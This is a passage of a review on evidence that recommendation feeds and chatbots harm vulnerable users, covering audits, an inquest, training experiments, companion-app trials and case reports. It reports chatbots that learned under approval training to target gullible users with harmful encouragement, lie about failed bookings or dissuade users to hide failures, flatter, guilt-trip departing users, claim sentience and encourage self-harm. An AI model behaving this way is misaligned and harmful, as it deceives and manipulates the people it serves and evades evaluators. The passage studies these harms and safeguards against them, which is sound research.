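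Studies of donated data, meaning records that users give to researchers, can reach the opposite conclusion. Mozilla's RegretsReporter project collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching. According to Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, the project found that the recommendation algorithm was responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos. People without such regrets have little reason to take part, so the project can't show how common the problem is.

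Volunteers' records can be incomplete even when the volunteers are completely honest. When Amnesty's team exported the histories of its automated accounts from TikTok, 10% to 15% of the videos the accounts had watched were missing.

### What the companies found

Platforms can compare what people see with how they feel without using bots or donated data. Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) revealed that Meta had done this in an internal study. The company surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–2024 school year about whether they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Researchers then examined a sample of the posts each had seen over three months. The figures below come from the full text of the story in Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*.

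| | Often felt bad about their bodies (223) | Other teenagers (926) |
|---|---|---|
| Posts about bodies or related to eating disorders | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| All provocative or distressing posts | 27% | 13.6% |

The unhappy group was 19% of the sample. If every teenager saw the same number of posts, that group would have received 43% of all the posts about bodies or eating disorders. Such posts would have made up under 5% of everything the whole sample saw, an average that would hide how concentrated the exposure was.

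The researchers wrote that they could not establish "the causal direction of these findings", because unhappy teenagers might have been seeking out the material. The survey asked teenagers how they felt after using Instagram, which makes the direction harder to establish because it relied on them to judge the app's effect. Surveying the same teenagers again some months later would be more informative, because it could show whether earlier exposure predicted a change.

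Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. Meta had designed the tools to catch posts that broke its rules, and most of this material did not. A company can therefore enforce its rules and still deliver a great deal of content that its own advisers want it to limit. Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, said the study showed the company's commitment to understanding young people's experiences. He added that since July 2025 Meta had halved the amount of age-restricted content shown to teenagers on Instagram.

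In 2017 The Australian reported on a leaked Facebook document that described how the company could tell when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook replied that it did not offer tools to target people by their emotional state. The document is evidence that the company could infer such states, but not that its feed exploited them.

Machidon also describes internal TikTok documents in which employees linked compulsive use to anxiety and poorer memory, and in which reducing compulsive use was "not a priority for any other team". This account is third-hand, since it relies on an analysis of legal briefs, and lawyers suing a company choose the documents most damaging to it.

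### The Molly Russell inquest

An inquest, unlike an audit, can examine what a real person saw. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in November 2017. In 2022 the coroner, Andrew Walker, found that both depression and "the negative effects of online content" had played a part in her death by self-harm, as quoted in Parenting for Digital Future's *Coroner finds social media contributed to 14-year-old Molly Russell’s death* (2022).

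According to *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety*, published by the family's law firm, Leigh Day, the coroner also said that algorithms sometimes produced "binge periods" of images, videos and text, some of which the platforms had selected without Molly requesting them.

Amnesty cites the investigation's finding that she viewed 16,000 Instagram posts in her last six months, of which roughly 13% related to suicide, depression or self-harm. That is about 2,100 posts, or 11 a day. Audits mostly report such material as a share of the feed, but a person's exposure also depends on how long they scroll and whether the posts come in bursts.

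A Meta representative told the inquest that the content was "nuanced and complicated" and that people with suicidal thoughts should be able to express themselves online. The second point has some merit, because removing every sad post could isolate people who need to talk. But it supports letting people publish such posts more than it supports recommending many of them to a depressed child.

The inquest is strong evidence about one person because the coroner could consider her illness, her viewing records and witness testimony together. It can't show how many others were harmed, or what would have happened if the platforms had recommended less of this material. A more recent inquest was more tentative. In October 2026, a coroner in Norfolk said suicide-related material on TikTok could have influenced another 14-year-old girl's decision to end her life, according to EconoTimes' *Molly Rose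 Foundation Urges TikTok Algorithm Inquiry After Girl's Death*.

### How the evidence fits the harmful-loop test

| Evidence | Did the system's choices change the person? | Did the change bring more of the same? | Was the person worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok audits | Not tested | Only the app's response to attention | Not tested |
| YouTube browsing records | Not tested | Little sign of it for extreme videos | Not tested |
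| Meta's internal study | Possibly | Possibly | Unhappy, but the cause is unclear |
| Molly Russell inquest | Yes, in the coroner's judgement | Not established | Yes |

These results concern different people, platforms and kinds of content, so they can't simply be combined. The audits show that TikTok's feed responds to attention, and the inquest found that material on other platforms contributed to a girl's death. It is plausible that her worsening depression made her linger more on this material and so brought her more of it, but these findings don't establish that.

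To fill the middle column, researchers could ask volunteers for their viewing records and a short symptom questionnaire every month. Feeds include some videos by chance, so researchers could check whether people who received a larger share of frightening ones this way later became more anxious, then watched similar videos for longer and received more of them. Meta has already linked survey answers to viewing records for more than a thousand teenagers, so it could run such a study more easily than outside researchers.

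## Training experiments, trials and case reports on chatbots

When a feed detects that a woman lingers on videos about heart attacks, it still has to find more of them, and they compete with other videos for places in the feed. A chatbot writes each reply to fit what she has just typed, so it can't run out of material about her particular fear, and the subject changes only if she or the chatbot changes it. In the feed model, both differences would raise g, the share of a topic that carries over into the next round.

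A feed has to infer the woman's fear from her pauses, but she may tell a chatbot that her father died of a heart attack at 50 and that her arm tingles at night. These disclosures become her psychological profile for the length of the conversation, or longer if the chatbot has a memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot on weekdays for four weeks. On average, they rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100.

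A single chatbot reply may not show the harm, just as a single sad video may not. Reassuring her once about the tingling arm is kind, but doing it every night for a year may keep the worry going. In *Affective AI Safety*, Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026) argue that emotional harms often build up over weeks or months, so tests that grade one reply at a time miss them.

### A model trained on its users' approval

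Users' ratings cost nothing to collect, which gives companies a reason to train chatbots on them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what such training could do in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all their test conversations.

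Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers treated the best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated as thumbs-down, trained the model to write more like the thumbs-up conversations and less like the thumbs-down ones, and repeated the process with the updated model. They did this in four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations in all.

| Setting | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
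|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them |
| Booking help | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim that it had worked, or to talk them out of the trip |
| Action advice | A good experience after trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks and nudge them toward it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

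The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. It emerged in conversations of only one or two exchanges, without the long planning horizon of the recommenders that shifted users' preferences in simulations. The team also tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, but training became too unstable to show whether a longer horizon made the behaviour worse. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) learned similar behaviour.

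### How the model singled out 2% of users

In the first tests, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, which is unrealistic for therapy talk because many people would prefer honest advice. The team therefore divided the users into two groups. The model could win the approval of "gameable" users by harmful means, and background text in the prompt hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The text suggested that the other users were independent and made their own decisions.

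Even when only 2% of users could be gamed, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest suitable advice. In one demonstration, the same model gave opposite advice to two users who differed only in how their character was described.

A hypothetical scoring system shows why such a small group matters. Encouragement earns 1 point from a gameable user and loses 1 point with anyone else, while sound advice earns 0 points from a gameable user and 1 point from anyone else.

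| Policy | Average score with 2% gameable users |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 |
| Encouragement for everyone | −0.96 |
| Encouragement for gameable users only | 1.00 |

Targeting raises the score by only 0.02 points, but the score doesn't penalize it. A rule that treated everyone alike would either give up that gain or lose far more points.

The researchers made vulnerable users fairly easy to recognise. The effect persisted when they stopped telling the model that these users were gullible, but the two groups were still more clearly distinct than real people are. As in the recommender simulations, the researchers built in the weakness that the model exploited, so the experiment can't show how many such users exist. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough to produce the effect, and some people almost certainly would give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that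 endorsed a bad idea they already liked.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

The team first tried mixing ordinary safety training into each round. In therapy talk this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree with users), so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

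The researchers then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried filtering with a general instruction, a set of written principles, and a five-point harm scale, as well as a version that turned the rejected replies into examples of what not to write. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In therapy conversations and political questions, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed.

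When the model helped people book trips, the filter stopped it from lying about failed bookings. It learned instead to steer people away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. Customers would eventually discover that a booking didn't exist, but they might never realise that a chatbot had talked them out of a trip because its booking tool was broken.

Standard tests were also poor at detecting targeting. When 2% of users in therapy conversations were gameable, the trained model scored no differently on sycophancy and toxicity than it had before training. The test questions did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

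When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answer. Even so, someone reading it for signs of ill intent would mostly have found concern for the user.

### Later experiments on targeting

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the four settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the simulated users were gameable. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others, and compared this gap with the model's size.

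| Setting | Rank correlation between model size and extra harm to gameable users |
|---|---|
| Therapy talk | −0.84 |
| Action advice | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models were thus safer in one setting and more exploitative in the other two. To find out why, the researchers changed the action-advice setting in stages. They presented the chatbot as a therapist, then described vulnerable users explicitly, then made both groups' messages similar in style. After all three changes, the results approached those for therapy talk. Larger models seemed to respond to explicit warnings with more caution, but they were also better at noticing when someone's tone invited approval. Chatbots are seldom told that a real user is vulnerable, so the action-advice result may be the more relevant one.

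The training method probably mattered too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so training could reinforce only behaviour that a model already produced fairly often. The earlier team selected the 10 best and 10 worst of 160 conversations in each round, which gave a rare but well-rated harmful reply a better chance of becoming common. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training became about as exploitative in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models, so the protection there seems to come from safety training rather than size alone.

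A model's behaviour before training was a poor predictor of harm afterwards. In therapy conversations, three models from one family showed no gap between the two groups of users before training, but the models differed widely after it. Of seven safety benchmarks, only the one for sycophancy helped predict harm, and it did so well only for action advice. These results come from small models and simulated users, and may not hold for the much larger models in today's leading chatbots.

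### Where sycophancy comes from

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that three models scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy before preference training as after it. Preference training uses people's choices between two replies, and many researchers blame it for sycophancy. Before that stage, the models had learned from large amounts of text and from example answers. The study compared copies that the developers had published from each stage of training. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

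*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that a common test, which counts how often a model changes its answer under pressure, fails to separate how strongly the user's claim moves the model from how firmly the model held its first answer. Later training mainly changes how firmly the model holds its first answer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how raters' preference for agreement can pass into a chatbot, but it assumes unlimited data and perfect optimization.

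These findings are a good reason not to attribute every flattering reply to user ratings. They don't refute the targeting experiments, because Yang and colleagues studied training on fixed sets of preferred and rejected replies, while Williams and colleagues repeatedly trained a model on the reactions of users who rewarded harm. A chatbot could be sycophantic before a company collects any user ratings and become more so afterward.

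### OpenAI's withdrawn update

Something like this may have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

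The GPT‑4o update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that chatbots' memories of users could worsen sycophancy in some cases. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

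Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so the company released it. None of the tests required for launch specifically measured sycophancy. The user trial was badly suited to detecting it because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal OpenAI had just added to training. OpenAI later promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

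This episode is strong evidence that a company can soon regret releasing a model that users rate well. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update combined several changes and the account comes from OpenAI itself. The account does not show that the model singled out vulnerable people, but averages from a small trial would probably have missed such targeting.

### Companion apps that delay goodbyes

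Some chatbots try to keep a person talking when she wants to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six apps that offer artificial friends or partners. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye.

Across five of the apps, 37.4% of responses used emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a well-being app, never used it. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included guilt, for example implying that the chatbot would suffer alone, and fear of missing out, for example hinting that it had something more to share.

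The audit doesn't show that training on engagement caused these replies. Williams and colleagues note that Chai's developer has published research on training chatbots for engagement, yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps. In three of the others, the researchers chose popular characters at random, so some replies may have come from how those characters were written.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics worked by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The chatbot's reply varied at random, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

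| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint of something more to share | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pleading not to be left | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment and guilt did not. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In three quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. An app that measured engagement by counting messages would have included replies such as "You can't stop me."

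A minute or so of extra chat is a minor burden, and the experiment did not measure harm. It used the same lines on everyone, so it doesn't show that an app can find the line that works best on a lonely user. Guilt may affect people more after months with a companion chatbot than after 15 minutes with an unfamiliar one. In another experiment, manipulative goodbyes made people more inclined to stop using the app, so a company that wants users to return has some reason to avoid them.

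### Four weeks with a chatbot

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a longer trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

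On average, participants became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could explain both changes. People who used the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But people chose how long to talk, and some may have talked more because they were already having a lonely month.

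Voice users appeared less lonely and less dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. This comparison is less reliable than it looks, because matching people by time undoes some of the benefit of assigning them at random. People talked to the expressive voice for about six minutes a day and typed for just over four, so matching them at six minutes compares a typical voice user with a text user who was keener than most.

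Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended conversations did, but less dependent on the chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's behaviour more directly, by adjusting the internal activity of one language model to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 people to these versions, to talk about either politics or their own feelings. The typical model released in 2025 fell somewhat toward the warm end of this range.

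At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to four points, partly because ratings of the warm versions fell and partly because ratings of the cold ones rose. But people grew more attached over the month. They felt about six points sadder when conversations with the warm versions ended, and this sadness grew mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access.

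People liked the chatbots less over time but grew more attached to them, a pattern researchers also look for in addiction. A company that trained a chatbot on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people would like a warm one a month later. Four weeks of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health, though this doesn't show that it caused harm. Moderately warm versions produced the most liking and attachment.

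*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes another trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming, which gives some reason for caution about claims that AI companions are addictive.

Results outside such trials are mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some studies link heavy use to loneliness and dependence, others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, and others find no measurable effect. Trials that assign ordinary adults a few minutes of use a day can't show the effects on someone who talks to a companion for six hours every night.

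### Delusions in long conversations

Evidence on the most serious harms comes from people who have already suffered them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages, about 20,000 per person, from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' nearly as closely as the researchers' labels matched each other.

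More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them about a third of the time.

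Conversations tended to last much longer after a message that expressed romantic interest or friendship. Moore and colleagues note that such messages might prolong a conversation or might be more common among people who are already deeply involved.

The logs record in unusual detail what happened to these 19 people, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens. Many of the 19 came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusions. They also didn't include a comparison group of ordinary users, whom chatbots may flatter almost as often.

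*Technological folie à deux* (2025) proposes a loop that could produce such conversations. Folie à deux is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In the proposed loop, a person describes a strange belief, the chatbot agrees and elaborates, and the person returns with more conviction and detail, which the chatbot builds on in its next reply.

A chatbot's agreement could mislead even someone who isn't ill. Suppose a chatbot agrees with 90% of true ideas and 80% of false ones, so its agreement is almost useless as evidence. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance that strangers are following her should raise that estimate to about 14% after the chatbot agrees three times. But if she believes it agrees with only 30% of false ideas, the same three replies will raise her estimate to 75%. Her estimate should actually stay below 14%, because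 replies in one conversation repeat each other.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that the name is more figurative than accurate. In the classic condition, a psychotic person passes a delusion on to someone who isn't psychotic, whereas a chatbot has no illness to pass on. This is a fair criticism of the label, but the loop requires only that the chatbot agree too readily and that the person take its agreement seriously.

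### Causing an illness or making it worse

News reports often call these cases "AI psychosis", which *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes is not a formal diagnosis. The term also does not distinguish between several possibilities. A chatbot might make a healthy person ill, bring on an illness that would have come later, or worsen an existing one. It might also have no effect, and heavy use may instead be a symptom, since people who are becoming manic sleep less and may write thousands of messages to anything that answers. Delusions have long involved technology, and in 1919 psychiatrists were already describing patients who believed in an "influencing machine".

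*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him messages about a secret "mission" when doctors diagnosed psychosis. He later began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot, and six weeks of medication brought little improvement. The chatbot probably did not cause his illness, but it might have hindered his recovery.

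In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his 30s whose episode they attribute to a drug or other substance. His chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. That could be dangerous even if the substance alone caused the illness, because a patient who distrusts his doctors may refuse treatment.

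*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose case points more strongly to a chatbot's influence because of the order of events. Her chat log began three months before she reached hospital, and the chatbot's replies had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she also arrived with a cold, a mild fever and confusion, and had not slept at all for a week. A physical illness might have caused some of her symptoms, and her questions about past lives might have been early signs of psychosis.

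Reviews disagree about how many people were ill beforehand. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) says that many cases involved existing mental health conditions, while *Rethinking AI Psychosis* stresses that the diagnosis is unknown in most cases. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a person's vulnerabilities combine with heavy use and a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements, but they call this mechanism provisional. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* proposes a similar loop based on cases and commentaries, at least some of which don't measure how much people used the chatbot.

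Lawsuits may eventually make more records public. According to Moore and colleagues, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging that its product had contributed to dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. Filing a lawsuit doesn't establish that its allegations are true.

### What prevalence figures can show

Companies can count warning signs across far more people than any clinic sees. Moore and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of mental health problems such as suicidal intentions, and Anthropic's estimate that users seek emotional support, advice or companionship in 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude. In the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 33% of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations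 rather than people, so it doesn't conflict with the survey's.

None of these figures measures harm. Suppose that 30 in every 100,000 adults develop psychosis each year whether or not they use a chatbot. Among a chatbot's 100 million adult users, that would be 30,000 people a year, many of whom would probably mention their delusions to it. If the chatbot raised the risk by a tenth, it would cause 3,000 more cases a year. That would be a serious public health problem, but no one could distinguish those 3,000 cases from the rest using the company's count or any single medical history.

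Health records could help if researchers compared similar people who did and did not use chatbots heavily before they fell ill. Moore and colleagues describe a first step, a search of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. The search could find only cases that a psychiatrist had recorded, and it can't show what would have happened to those patients without a chatbot.

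### People whom chatbots help

Chatbots also help some people with the same kinds of distress. Moore and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than those on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, as it was in the virtual reality trials, but this trial measured symptoms, which most studies of engagement don't. De Freitas and colleagues, who reported the manipulative goodbyes, had earlier found that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness, apparently because people feel heard.

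Because users get those benefits, a company that thinks its chatbot has made people too attached may hurt some of them by restricting it abruptly. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its companions, some users reported reactions similar to grief.

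## Technical limits on the optimization

Engineers can limit a system's goal, the content it may show, the information it may use and its final choices, and people can supervise all of these. Safeguards need testing as much as the systems they limit, because Replika's abrupt restriction upset some users.

### Targets that punish overshooting

A setpoint is the simplest alternative to maximization, but an ordinary setpoint penalizes too much fear and too little equally, as the reward in the virtual spider program did. Suppose a player's fear is 3 out of 10, the target is 5, and the penalty is the squared distance from the target. The next scare has a 70% chance of raising her fear to 5 and a 30% chance of raising it to 8. The penalty for leaving her alone is (3 − 5)² = 4. The average penalty for the scare is 0.3 × (8 − 5)² = 2.7, so the controller delivers it. If the designers weight overshooting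 four times as heavily, the scare's average penalty rises to 10.8 and the controller leaves her alone.

The designers have to decide how many dull moments to accept in order to avoid one fright, and the factor of four is only one possible answer. The controller also needs a good estimate of the 30%, which it won't have for a new player.

### A budget for harm

Constrained optimization keeps engagement as the goal but limits the harm that the system may cause on the way:

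maximize E[engagement] subject to E[harm] ≤ d

Engineers often solve such problems with a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a price. The system maximizes

E[engagement] − λ(E[harm] − d)

where λ is the price of one unit of harm. Training raises the price when harm is over budget and lowers it, though never below zero, when harm is under budget.

Suppose a calm video gets 5 minutes of viewing and causes 1 unit of harm, while a frightening one gets 6 minutes and causes 5 units. The limit is an average of 2 units of harm per video, and the feed scores each video by its viewing minutes minus a penalty for each unit of harm. With a penalty of 0.1 minutes per unit, the calm video scores 4.9 and the frightening one 5.5, so the feed shows only frightening videos and exceeds the limit. With a penalty of 0.3, the scores are 4.7 and 4.5, so it shows only calm ones. The penalty settles near 0.25,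 where the two scores are equal, and a quarter of the videos shown are frightening. Average viewing is then 5.25 minutes, and average harm is 2 units.

That average could mean that a quarter of every user's feed is frightening, or that a quarter of users see only frightening videos. The optimization favors the second arrangement if those users linger longest on such videos. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that a budget that holds on average does not guarantee safety in any individual case. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, similarly note that the best policy on average may be worse for certain individuals.

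Limiting harm in the worst cases would help. For example, the average harm among the worst-off 5% of users would be 2 in the even arrangement and 5 in the concentrated one, so a limit of 3 on that average would allow only the even arrangement. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a recommender along these lines, built by Singh and colleagues, that maximizes positive feedback while limiting people's cumulative exposure to health risks. In an advertising test reported in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015), programs with this kind of limit earned fewer clicks on average but did better in their worst cases. A bad case in that test was a customer who rarely clicked, so the test is stronger evidence that the mathematics works than that such limits protect users.

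Every version of the budget depends on how well the system measures harm. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images under two budgets, one limiting how often it helps with harmful requests and the other how often it refuses harmless ones. The second budget prevents the model from meeting the first by refusing every request. A feed would need a similar safeguard if it could meet its harm budget by hiding every sad video. But both budgets apply to rates that an automated scorer reports. If the scorer misses half the harm, the true rate is twice the reported rate, and training may favour the kinds of harm it misses. Something similar happened in the chatbot experiments, where a filter removed lies about bookings but did not stop the model from talking people out of their trips.

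*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on a method that trains separate scores for helpfulness and harm. It adds a statistical guarantee that the model will probably stay within a set limit on the harm score. The guarantee accounts for chance errors in the data, but it can't correct a harm score that measures the wrong thing.

### When a penalty for harm changes nothing

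A recommender can contribute to harm without showing anything harmful. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models a service that recommends only harmless films to users who can also find harmful ones elsewhere. The service maximizes the chance of a click minus λ times the chance that the user picks a harmful film.

If users' tastes never change, the penalty does not affect the best policy, however large λ is, because the recommendations most likely to get a click are also the ones most likely to keep the user away from harmful films.

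The result is different if tastes move toward whatever people watch. A harmless film that resembles harmful ones may win the most clicks today but strengthen the user's taste for the harmful ones. Chee and colleagues tested this on 100 users and 100 popular films in each of five genres. They set the users' starting tastes from real ratings and simulated the rest. In science fiction, users picked a harmful film 5.4% of the time under a policy that treated tastes as fixed, and 3.7% under one that planned for tastes to change. The second policy also raised the chance of a click from 75% to 81%. Harm was lower and clicks were higher under that policy in the other four genres too.

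The test counted a film as harmful if IMDb's guide for parents rated it "Severe" for anything, including swearing, so it reveals little about psychological harm. But it does suggest that a company shouldn't assume a penalty works just because the formula includes one.

### Penalties for shifting preferences

Carroll and colleagues tried to stop their long-horizon recommender from pushing simulated users toward tastes that were easier to satisfy. They changed its objective from engagement alone to the sum of the three values compared earlier, which measure how well the content matches the user's current tastes, her starting tastes and the tastes she would have had with random recommendations.

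Engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. The value of the content rose from about zero to 6.21 when measured by the users' starting tastes, and from −1.09 to 4.57 when measured by the tastes they would have had with random recommendations.

Those results relied on knowing the simulated users' true preferences, which no company knows for real users. The researchers therefore trained a second model on 7,500 short records of what users were offered and what they chose, and used it to simulate users during training. The resulting recommender did almost as well, with a total of 15.52 on the three values compared with 16.05. The second model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It gave an unpenalized recommender a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, making a harmful system look about twice as good as it was, although it still ranked that system below the penalized one.

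The method assumes a model of how preferences lead to choices, which real people may not fit. It also resists good changes along with bad ones. If a woman's health anxiety was already growing, her tastes under random recommendations might include many alarming videos, and a feed that calmed her would score lower. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* treats this kind of trade-off as probably unavoidable, whatever the objective.

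### Ignoring the gains from changing someone

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes letting the person change but not counting any reward the system gains through that change. It calls a part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and its desired state is hard to specify, as with a person's preferences. The system calculates its reward as if the delicate part had developed in some default way, such as staying as it was or changing as it would under random recommendations.

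Their simplest example is a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the robot could push him into a river. An ordinary reward maximizer pushes him in. A robot with a path-specific objective calculates the short path's reward as if the person were still blocking it, which gives zero, so it takes the long path.

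The same rule would change the result in the earlier invented example, where a frightening video lost a minute of viewing now but gained ten later by making the viewer uneasy. A path-specific objective would estimate her later viewing as if she had stayed calm, so the ten extra minutes would not count, and the system would choose the calm video, which gets five minutes of viewing to the frightening video's four. If the frightening video itself got six minutes, the system would still choose it, and she would still end up uneasy.

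Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, treating users' interests as delicate. The method slowed the drift in those interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. It did not stop the drift, because every article shown raised interest in its topic, and even random recommendations had some effect.

The method is therefore safe only where side effects are unlikely to do harm, a condition the researchers call stability. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people hear arguments from many directions. Fear of a heart attack is probably less stable in someone prone to panic. The method also allows a system to exploit changes it had no incentive to cause. If the person falls into the river by accident, the robot takes the short path. Similarly, a feed with the same kind of objective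 could keep exploiting a fear the viewer already had.

### Limits on the content and the dose

A limit on measured fear does not limit the intensity of the content. In the habituation model described earlier, a game that holds fear at 5 has to double the intensity of its content, from 5 to 10, after five sessions. A rule that fear must never exceed 6 would not prevent this, because fear stays at 5.

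Suppose the designers also cap intensity at 8. The game reaches the cap in the fourth session, and the player's fear then falls to 4 in the fifth and 3.2 in the sixth. The cap may make the game dull for her.

Limiting how much the intensity can rise each session is a weaker safeguard, though it gives people time to notice the escalation. If intensity can rise by at most 0.5 a session, the player's fear gradually falls to 2.5 and stays there, while the content keeps getting stronger for as long as she plays.

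An intensity cap of 8 might be far too high for a player who sensitizes, but the limit on fear still protects her. A game therefore needs both limits, and it needs to record both intensity and fear. Fear that stays steady as intensity rises suggests habituation, while fear that rises at constant intensity suggests sensitization.

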